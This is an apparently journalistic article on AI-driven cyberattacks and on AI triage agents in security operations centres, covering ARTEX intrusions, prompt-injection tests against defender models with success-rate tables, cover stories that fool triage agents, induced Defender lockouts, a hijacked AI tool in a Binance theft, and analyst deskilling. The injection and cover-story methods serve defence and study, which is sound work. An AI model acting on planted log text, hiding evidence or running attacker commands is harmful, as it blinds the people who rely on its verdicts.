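The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Some led to break-ins and others put services out of action, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, mostly default or leaked passwords, faulty settings and poorly protected connections between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

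In a 13 November notice, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several intrusions at once. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) adds that the tool is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

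The FBI's examples included a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which data on about 67,000 people was stolen. CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to one attacker in China who was after money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

Another example was an attack through a cloud backup service with more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to those accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which may have failed.

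On 5 December, after break-ins at several US agencies, the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been using AI for several stages of an intrusion since at least October, with limited human involvement. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China carried out the break-ins using ARTEX, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The agencies have not confirmed this, and China denies it.

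CISA has also responded to many incidents involving such tools. It found that they change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the attackers' methods or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

That assessment covers the tools attackers have used so far. At OpenAI, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws. They ran partly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the company expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Fixing weak passwords would remove the easiest routes in, but it would not stop an agent that can find a new flaw.

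### Speed, noise and ordinary precautions

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that an attacker typing commands by hand sends at most about 40 an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. An analyst can't follow an attack step by step when a command arrives every 2.4 seconds, but a rule that counts unusual bursts of activity can detect it.

A whole campaign may still take days. In an attack on educational institutions described by the security company Kaspersky, human attackers broke in, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the agent spread to other machines and copied a database in less than an hour. A security team would have had days to respond if it had noticed the break-in or the mapping, but only minutes if it had noticed nothing until the last stage.

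Deciding how to respond to an attack often takes longer than detecting it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. Automatic containment is one way to shorten this delay. CISA recommends the simpler step of naming in advance the people who may order containment and practising the response.

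Many of the official recommendations slow an agent down without anyone having to react. Sign-in methods that don't rely on a password alone make leaked passwords much less useful. Dividing a network into separate parts keeps an intruder on an accountant's laptop away from the payroll server, and limiting each account's permissions reduces what a stolen account can reach. Capping requests per account takes away much of the agent's speed.

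Roth goes further and argues that companies should shut down every service, plug-in and supplier connection that they can't justify. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small company's forgotten website attracted little attention. Agents are cheap enough that attackers can now use them to examine such a site closely.

Most intrusions still begin in familiar ways. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026), the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations started with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. The report covers the year to the end of August, so it mostly predates the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks.

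The NCSC also recommends tripwires, such as a fake password stored where no legitimate user would look. Agents currently favour speed over stealth, so they are likely to set these off. The alerts are easier to triage than most because nobody has an ordinary reason to use the password. If attackers make their agents slower and more careful, tripwires may work less often, but the attackers will also lose some of their speed advantage.

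## Attackers who manipulate the defender's AI

An attacker who can't avoid detection may try to influence the detection software. This is possible because a defending AI works on material the attacker supplies. Logs record the usernames an intruder tries, the web addresses they request and the names of the programs they run, exactly as the intruder chose them. A triage agent has to read those logs, and automatic containment has to react to what the intruder does.

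Attackers can plant text that a defender's AI system treats as an instruction, trigger the AI's defences in a way that harms its owner, or take over an AI tool and use its access themselves.

### Text planted in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the evidence it examines as a single stream of text. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers test AI agents, explains that an agent has no structural way to separate the two. If an attacker plants text in the evidence, the model may treat that text as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection.

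Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security operations centers (SOCs) make it unusually easy to manipulate the defender's AI. An attacker who plants text in a web page has to wait for the victim's AI to open it, but a SOC automatically logs the attacker's traffic, where its AI can read it. The same request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

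Researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by asking it to give a verdict on invented attack logs, summarise them or recommend a response. They planted four kinds of text in the logs and tested each kind on 120 logs for every combination of task and defence. Plain commands to ignore the evidence rarely worked, and commands disguised as encoded data never did. False claims to come from the SOC's own staff worked much better, as did text that imitated the formatting of a finished verdict.

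The table gives the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best, since a capable attacker would choose that one.

| Defence | Attack called benign | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus filtering out suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus restricting the answer to set options | 33% | 38% | 20% |

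Pandey and Bhujang's own averages are lower, at 26.6% without a defence and 11.8% with the best one, because they include the kinds of text that seldom worked. Differences of less than about nine points could be due to chance.

A misleading summary is harder to notice than a wrong verdict. In the test where 96% of summaries were misleading, the model almost never called the attack benign outright. It left the attack out or played it down, so software that looks for wrong labels would not catch the problem. An analyst who reads only the summary may miss it too.

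The way an analyst phrases a request can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima (2026) attacked an AI agent that collects evidence from infected computers through the forensic tool Velociraptor. Nakajima planted an instruction on the infected computer for the agent to report that it had found no threat, then ran 50 trials for each of four models and four ways of phrasing the request. The table shows how often the agent obeyed the planted instruction.

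| Request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and answer format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Nakajima's fixed format required a verdict, a confidence score, reasons and the supporting evidence. It protected the agent far better than set options protected GPT-4o-mini, probably because Pandey and Bhujang imposed their options only after the model had written its answer. By then the planted text had already affected its judgement. The fixed format stops the analyst from asking a quick question, and an attacker who expects it may find text that still works.

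Attempts to manipulate a defender's AI have also appeared outside the laboratory. Nakajima cites malware, described by the security company Check Point, that contained text instructing AI tools to report that they had found nothing.

### Cover stories

Newer models mostly ignore planted commands, but plausible false information still misleads some of them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two Google models as triage agents in a simulated company network. Planted commands made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite close one attack it would otherwise have escalated, but had no such effect on Gemini 4.

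Canale then had another model play an attacker who could write cover stories, see the verdict and try again. A cover story might claim that colleagues had authorised a suspicious program for urgent repairs. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt, or about four attacks out of 24, and no more in three further attempts.

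Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't stop it from believing a cover story, because a cover story is false information rather than an instruction. It could fool a person too. The test gave the attacker an advantage by revealing the verdicts. Real intruders seldom see a SOC's verdicts, but they can practise on the same model if it is publicly available.

A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents of various kinds, not security tools in particular. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries, though each failure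 would leave another suspicious record. A model's family and training affected its vulnerability more than its capability did, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the safest.

Attack success rates also depend on how researchers count. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored one set of test runs, and the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The first method had counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was aiming for, regardless of what the agent did with it. Another fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them but still counted each one as an attack, which makes an agent look safer than it is. A team that tests its own tool therefore has to check whether the planted text reached the agent and what the agent then did.

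### Limiting what a misled agent can close

Since no defence stops every manipulation, a team also needs to limit what a misled agent can do. Canale's system lets the model close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident and separate software scores the risk below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. These conditions cut the cover stories' success rate from 56% to 30% with Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% with Gemini 4. The risk score is probably more dependable than the model's confidence, which a convincing cover story can also raise.

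The limits create more work for analysts. With Flash-Lite, they raised false positives from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. That is manageable in Canale's simulated company of 200 people, but would be harder to manage in a larger organisation.

A fuller version of the system sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and combined evidence from several sources. Of the 127 attacks it detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of what Gemini 4 concluded. Canale's simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks that did depend on the model's judgment, and failed each time. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but the attack had also set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks are too few to show that the system is safe, but these two cases show why it helps to have alerts that don't all depend on the same text.

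Separating data from instructions is easy if it only means marking the log fields. Filtering out suspicious phrases is riskier because the filter may remove evidence, so analysts should still be able to open the original record. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict.

A citation doesn't help if the attacker wrote the cited field. When a log entry mentions an approved repair, the agent should look for the approval in a system the attacker can't write to, such as the IT department's list of planned work. This only works if the list is up to date. Staff often start urgent repairs before anyone has recorded them, and alerts about those repairs would have to go to a person.

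### Provoking the defence into harming its owner

An attacker can also manipulate a defence without planting text for it to read. Automatic containment reacts to behaviour, so someone can trigger it on purpose by acting suspiciously enough. Enriquez tested this on Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (SANS Institute, May 2026).

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test in which Enriquez, a student, set up a network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them. Once Defender detected an attack with enough confidence, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible.

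The accounts behaved as if an intruder were using them, so Defender did not mistake harmless activity for an attack. High precision, such as Microsoft's 99%, does not protect against this. Enriquez criticises the software for estimating how likely an attack is without consistently accounting for how its response will affect the whole organisation.

The test was small, and Enriquez built the network for it. It doesn't show whether an attacker could lock out a company with thousands of accounts, or how many accounts the attacker would first have to control. An intruder who already has an administrator's password can also do worse things than get the account disabled. But Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, warned that attackers can use such features to disrupt administrators' accounts and so delay the response. The delay could help someone stealing data elsewhere on the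 network.

Even without such an attacker, automatic containment can confuse analysts. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender was doing this, so they took the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Clearly labelling every automated action would take little effort and might have prevented the alarm.

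Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on, because turning it off significantly increases the risk from attacks in which minutes matter. It recommended targeted exclusions instead and said customers can reverse any action. After a lockout like the one in the test, however, there may be nobody who can sign in to reverse it.

### What an exempt account costs

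Exempting administrators' accounts from automation is the obvious protection, but attackers want those accounts most, and the automation would not stop an intruder who used one. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which Defender had blocked some of the accounts an attacker was using. Through other privileged accounts, the attacker distributed a setting that turned off Defender's protections, followed by ransomware.

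Exempting the most important servers carries a similar risk. Microsoft (2025) found that attackers broke into a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks it had seen. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine that spread the ransomware.

A narrower exemption gives up less protection. A company can exempt one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses for daily work, keep their passwords offline and raise an alert at every sign-in. Administrators' ordinary accounts then stay under automatic protection, and someone can still get in to undo a mistake. The company has to check regularly that the emergency accounts work and guard them carefully, because the software won't stop an intruder who obtains one.

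Security teams can also limit how much the software may do without a person. If it can disable at most five accounts an hour, an attacker can't use it to lock out the whole company. But if an intruder controls 20 accounts, 15 stay open until an analyst responds or the next hour begins. Enriquez calls for safeguards that consider an account's privileges as well as ones that limit the effect on the whole system.

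### Taking over the tool itself

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes Binance's preliminary report, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

According to that report, a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer in September to download a coding exercise onto a work computer. The exercise contained malware that Binance's endpoint protection missed. On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers. One had a token on his computer, a stored credential that gave permission to deploy software. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program and reached the service that authorises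 transfers from Binance's wallets.

The public still doesn't know how the AI tool helped the attackers. Binance hasn't said what the tool was (HeadTopics, *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*) or which of its functions the attackers abused (Mynavi News, *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表*, 2026). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes does not. News reports disagree on whether the attackers took over the two engineers' computers or their wallets. Computers seem more likely, given where the attackers found the token.

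These gaps matter because the published account fits three causes that need different remedies. The tool may have had a flaw, which Binance could repair. It may have given every employee too much access, in which case Binance would have to reduce its permissions. Or the attackers may have planted text for it to read. The account also doesn't establish that the tool was used for security work. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls and plans independent reviews, which may settle the question.

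Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked AI tool the new element in the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports his view that the other steps needed no AI and relied partly on overly broad permissions to deploy software. Requiring a second person to approve each deployment might therefore have stopped the theft even after the attackers had misused the AI tool, though it would also have slowed every ordinary release.

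### Read-only access and its limits

Nakajima's experiments show what an attacker can do by manipulating forensic tools, which often have extensive rights on the computers they examine. In demonstrations, planted text led the AI agent to run the attacker's program with higher access rights, spread to a second computer and send data to an outside server. Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding evidence, so it is unclear how reliably these takeovers work.

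Limiting the agent to an investigator role, in which it can collect evidence but can't run arbitrary commands, prevented the takeovers. Planted text could still hide evidence or make harmless programs look suspicious, so a team that restricts its agent this way still has to check the agent's conclusions.

Nakajima found the investigator role sufficient for most forensic work, but an agent restricted to that role can't isolate the computer once it has found an attack. A person or a separate tool has to do that, which brings back some of the delay that automatic containment is meant to remove.

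Read-only access also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the tool from searching the logs for administrators' names and important servers. The team can limit this by giving the tool only the access of the analyst using it, although the investigation then can't go beyond what that analyst can access. The team can also block the tool's connections to the outside, which is easier if the model runs on the organisation's own computers, as it did in the university SOC. Running the model there limits the team to models that its own hardware can run.

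## How analysts' jobs and skills change

Attackers can mislead an AI agent and its searches can miss evidence, so somebody has to check its work, usually the analysts who used to do that work themselves. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 500 SOC staff by Swimlane, which sells security automation. The respondents all worked at organisations that already used AI, and they reported spending more of their day reviewing its output.

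### Less searching, more checking

Analysts spend less of the day gathering evidence than they used to. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 security professionals in 2025. Many said that software now did much of the log review and initial triage, which left them more time to investigate and hunt for attacks. The survey covered machine learning in general, not language models. Of the respondents, 57% had no formal training in AI.

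Report writing and scripting have changed more than triage. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Among posts about tools already in use, 28% mentioned scripts and log queries, 26% reports and other documents, and only 18% triage or incident response. Analysts can test a script or reread a report before anyone relies on it, but a wrong triage verdict is harder to spot.

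Checking a tool's output can take more time than the tool saves. One Reddit user said their team replaced its playbook software with a language model and then spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents. Another user reported that average triage time fell from about 45 minutes to less than two. Nobody has verified either account, but favourable posts about efficiency outnumbered unfavourable ones by 54 to 10.

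Analysts also have to write down what they know so that tools can use it. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes how two graduate students spent six months in a company's SOC and built a tool that drafts log searches. The tool needed documents listing the steps of an investigation and the matching queries, but the analysts mostly kept these procedures in their heads. They were happy to discuss them but kept putting off writing them down until the SOC's director required it.

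The alerts that still reach people are less routine. One team described on Reddit lets a model assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to an analyst. The analyst's queue is shorter, but each case is likely to take longer and have no playbook.

### What practitioners say about the change

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they listed possible uses of language models, sketched an ideal workflow and rated its risks.

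In earlier studies, SOC staff complained mainly about false alarms. These participants worried more that a model might wrongly dismiss an attack and an analyst might then miss it. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

A SOC manager described how a language model could end up making decisions that nobody meant to give it. People find that the model works in daily life, so they start using it at work. One day they skip a review and nothing goes wrong, so they skip more of them. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output.

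Many participants wanted to adopt the tools anyway, because they felt that attackers and competitors left them no choice. One engineer called the pressure to adopt "immense". As a precaution, nearly all participants recommended having the model look up the organisation's own records before it answers, but only one mentioned doing this.

The interviews recorded fears and opinions and did not measure how many attacks were missed. All the participants had used language models, and most were from Western Europe. Asking them to design an ideal AI workflow may also have encouraged favourable answers, although the interviewers then had them argue against their own designs.

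In 18 of the Reddit posts, users said language models were good at removing false alarms. But 55 of 58 opinions on reliability were negative, as were 41 of 47 on letting the tools work without supervision. Only five posts described a tool handling any type of task entirely on its own.

Nath and colleagues also found that use was growing. Among posts that discussed adoption, the share reporting active use was 27% in the eleven months to September 2024 and 58% in the following eleven. The earlier figure is based on only 26 posts, nobody can confirm that the people posting work in a SOC, and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues.

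In a much larger survey, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) asked 720 analysts who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. Analysts preferred to leave the work entirely to people or entirely to software and had little desire to split it between them, which suggests a problem with sharing work between people and machines.

Most of the 25 interviewees, by contrast, wanted a model that assists while a person decides. The two studies covered different questions, and someone can dislike an arrangement but still think it the safest. Checking a machine's work all day may be tedious, particularly for someone who remains responsible for the result. A SOC that followed the survey respondents' preference would hand some kinds of alert entirely to software, with nobody checking them. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation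 gradually so that analysts accept it.

### How routine alerts train analysts

Junior analysts learn largely by repetition. Zorz describes them working through the same phishing trick dozens of times until they know what normal activity looks like and can notice when something is unusual. The university SOC also trains analysts for this reason. Banstola and colleagues report that it had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, but only two full-time analysts and two managers.

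Automated triage removes much of the practice analysts get from reviewing alerts. If a SOC gets 100 alerts a day and two analysts split them evenly, each sees 50. If an agent closes 90 of them, each analyst sees five a day and needs ten days to see as many as they used to see in one. Newcomers who see only the alerts the agent flagged as suspicious also have few chances to learn what harmless activity looks like.

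Nath and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because supervising the machine requires experience that analysts gain by doing the work the machine now does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes the same argument and warns of a generation that can operate powerful agents but can't correct them when they fail. Some interviewees also thought that only experts could reliably spot a language model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that these tools help juniors most.

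But routine work may teach less than this argument assumes. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry et al., 2026) points out that playbooks tell entry-level analysts what to do at each step and leave little room for reasoning. Analysts who never get beyond the playbook tend to stagnate, burn out and leave. Several Reddit users dismissed tier-1 work as clicking buttons. If they are right, a SOC could automate much of this work without losing good training, but would still need another way to teach people to investigate.

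The problem also predates language models. One Reddit user said their employer dismissed all eight of its tier-1 analysts because ordinary playbooks handled nearly everything. The analysts were still reviewing phishing reports by hand, and an AI tool later took over that task.

### What studies have measured

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well security analysts work unaided before and after they start using AI. The nearest evidence is self-reported. About a quarter of respondents to Swimlane's survey said AI had held back their skills. Of these, 91% found their work more satisfying with AI, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn. Managers therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal that analysts' skills are being held back.

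More than nine in ten respondents believed they could catch a wrong or incomplete recommendation. They are probably overconfident, judging by the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

Medical researchers have measured skill directly. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The result also may not apply to security analysts, because recognising a growth on a screen is quite different from piecing together an intrusion from logs.

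Other research is less direct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies that link sustained AI use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study of problem-solving outside security, questioned participants in three rounds, and their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. They may have become less able, or more realistic about their abilities.

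The consultancy Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030 because the teams depend too much on automation and AI. No published measurement of analysts supports such a precise figure. The evidence from medicine makes some loss plausible, but doesn't indicate how large or how fast it would be in a SOC.

Failure to learn a skill may be harder to notice than loss of one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, notes that lost skill shows up when people do worse on assessments they used to pass. An analyst who has used AI since their first day has no earlier result to compare, so a SOC would have to test them without the tool to find out what they can do.

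### Whether AI helps juniors advance sooner

Supporters of these tools reply that juniors can skip some drudgery and start on harder work earlier. The security chief who worried about missed attacks had also built a training assistant for new staff, mainly for an office in India with high turnover. It generates exercises by topic and skill level, and analysts earn badges that certify their skills. The chief said new staff now settled in much faster.

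Another interviewee had set up a knowledge base that juniors could question in ordinary language, which gave senior staff more time for other work. That is valuable for a small team, but senior analysts who answer fewer questions may learn less about what their juniors misunderstand.

*Non-Disruptive Disruption* reports that a month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use, and one said the tools helped them "learn more". At eSentire, analysts most often asked GPT-4 to explain a command. This can teach an analyst what the command does, but it can also let them rely on GPT-4 instead of remembering it.

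There is better evidence that AI helps beginners while they use it. The volunteers in Tariq and colleagues' experiment missed fewer intrusions when they had a model's help. To show that they also learned something, researchers would have to test them again without the model. It is reasonable to believe that juniors become useful sooner with AI, but there is little evidence on whether they become good at working without it.

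### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the staffing firm CyberSN's totals for job advertisements in the United States, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026).

| January to September | US cybersecurity job postings |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

The 2026 total is well below that of 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4% below that of 2024. CyberSN says it can't tell whether employers need fewer people or the market has returned to normal. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that jobs in defence, the category for analysts and engineers who run security controls, fell from 47.1% of postings in 2023 to 41.5%. Postings don't show how many people employers hired.

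In another count, demand in the G7 countries rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026). The figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that Cisco founded. The share of postings that required AI skills doubled over a year to 28.5%, while in CyberSN's data the share that mentioned AI hardly changed, at about 15%. The two counts cover different countries and months and probably define AI skills differently, so neither gives a reliable picture of the whole market.

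The consortium also found that postings with "senior" in the title grew by 65% and those with "junior" by 5.9%. But these figures are weak evidence about openings for beginners, because junior titles made up only 0.7% of all postings and most entry-level jobs probably have other titles.

Surveys suggest that employers need fewer beginners, but outright staff cuts seem less common. In an ISC2 survey from July 2026, 56% of security professionals said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era*. In a SANS Institute survey covered in Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026), nearly three-quarters of organisations said AI had influenced the make-up of their teams, but relatively few had reduced staff.

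Employers in the same survey found experienced people hardest to recruit. If many employers now leave junior posts unfilled, they will make that shortage worse in a few years, because fewer juniors will have become experienced analysts.

### Keeping skills in use

*AI as Teammate* proposes restoring lost skills by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. In a SOC, analysts can work some tickets without AI in every shift. The Companion saved about six minutes a ticket at the university, so an analyst who works two tickets a shift without it would spend about 12 minutes more. The team should pick those tickets at random, because analysts may otherwise choose the easy ones.

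A SOC can also make newcomers wait before they get the tool. The university let only experienced analysts use the Companion, which also gave beginners at least six months of practice by hand. A company that pays full salaries may be less willing to wait that long.

Trainees can practice on closed alerts without holding up live work. A trainee investigates an alert with the verdict hidden, then compares their conclusion with the recorded verdict. Since nearly all closed alerts are harmless, the team should include some alerts from past incidents or staged attacks.

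The reviewer should also ask for reasons, because the professional analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test often reached the right verdict without being able to explain it.

Some training leaves out the tools altogether. In *Toss If Perishable*, 25 students investigated a data theft or a ransomware attack at a fictional company. They started with a short description of the incident, a network diagram and a list of employees and their access rights. To see a log, they had to request it and explain why they wanted it. The researchers supplied short, readable extracts, so the students didn't need to know a query language. Each student wrote a report at the end.

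The exercise is meant to teach skills that outlast any particular product, such as deciding what to look for next and connecting pieces of evidence. The students enjoyed it and thought it would help their careers. The study had no comparison group and didn't follow them into jobs, so it doesn't show that they became better analysts.

All of this takes time, and employers in the SANS Institute's survey named time and budget as the biggest barriers to closing skills gaps. Only about four in ten of Swimlane's respondents said their organisation had formally rewritten analysts' roles, and a similar share said their duties had changed without a formal decision. Employers probably have to write work without AI into the role, or analysts will use the time AI saves to handle the next alert in the queue.

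## Setting limits on what the machine may decide

Analysts have limited hours for checking and for practice, so a team has to choose which decisions need a person. A single rule for everything the AI does won't work, because the same agent may close a duplicate alert one minute and propose shutting down a payment server the next. Each decision needs its own limit, and a team can set the limits in this order:

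1. List every decision the machine could make.
2. Estimate what each kind of mistake would cost.
3. Check whether someone can undo the action and how many systems it touches.
4. Run the machine silently beside people and compare the results.
5. Grant authority in steps, starting where mistakes are cheap.
6. Audit the decisions that nobody reviews.
7. Withdraw authority when results worsen.

### Listing decisions by consequence

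The list should name actions rather than products, since one product can take actions with very different consequences. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel proposes setting an AI agent's authority according to the consequences of each action. An agent could gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what, and some actions would stay off-limits.

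A small company's first list might look like this. The last column uses the four levels of authority, from recommending to acting alone.

| Decision | How to undo it | What a mistake affects | Who notices a mistake | Starting authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | The investigation | Whoever checks the report | Acts alone |
| Close an alert | Reopen it | Possibly the whole company | Perhaps nobody | Recommends |
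| Isolate a laptop | Release it remotely | One person | The user, within minutes | Acts under supervision |
| Disable an administrator's account | Another administrator restores it | Everything that person looks after | The administrator | Acts with approval |
| Shut down the payment server | Restart it and check for lost payments | Every customer | Everyone | Acts with approval |
| Delete files from an infected computer | Restore a backup, if one exists | One person, and any later investigation | The user, perhaps weeks later | Recommends |

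Closing an alert is easy to undo only if somebody learns of the mistake.

Security staff can fill in most of this table themselves, but they seldom know what an interruption costs the business. Slankamenac wants the organisation's leaders to say which processes nobody may interrupt and in which ones an agent may act immediately. For the second group, leaders would have to accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of the agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

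### When acting is cheaper than waiting

Once a team has estimated the costs, it can calculate how likely an attack must be before the software should act. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *W* the cost of acting wrongly (when there is no attack) and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Not acting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

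*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *p* × (*W* + *M*) > *W*, so the software should act when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and leaving an infected one connected costs $50,000. Isolating the laptop then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that it is infected is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%.

Suppose an unstopped attack on a payment server would cost $1,000,000, while taking the server offline costs $400,000 in lost sales whether or not there is an attack. *W* is then $400,000. *M* is $600,000, because the company would have lost the other $400,000 even if it had acted. The threshold is 400,000 / (400,000 + 600,000), or 40%. A team that set *M* at the full $1,000,000 would get 29% and shut the server down too readily.

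The table shows the expected cost of each choice at three probabilities.

| Chance of an attack | Isolate the laptop | Leave it connected | Shut down the server | Leave it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $498 | $250 | $398,000 | $3,000 |
| 20% | $400 | $10,000 | $320,000 | $120,000 |
| 60% | $200 | $30,000 | $160,000 | $360,000 |

At 20%, the same evidence justifies isolating the laptop and leaving the server alone.

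At a threshold of 1%, a company would accept up to 99 needless isolations, at a total cost of $49,500, to stop one attack. Slankamenac would tolerate only one or two mistakes in 100 actions, and Microsoft aims for about one in 100 with Defender. The formula allows more mistakes partly because it compares acting with doing nothing, while most teams can also ask an analyst.

Suppose an analyst always decides correctly, but an attack does a tenth of its damage while the software waits for the answer. For the laptop, asking costs *p* × $5,000 on average (ignoring the analyst's pay), and isolating it at once costs (1 − *p*) × $500. Acting without asking is cheaper only when *p* is above about 9%. For the server, a tenth of the $1,000,000 damage is $100,000, so the threshold rises from 40% to 400,000 / 500,000, or 80%. When nobody is on duty, the thresholds drop back to 1% and 40%. A company can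 therefore let software do more at night than during the day, but the software should ask for approval before shutting down the server whenever an analyst is available. Real analysts also make mistakes, which makes asking somewhat less attractive.

### What the formula takes for granted

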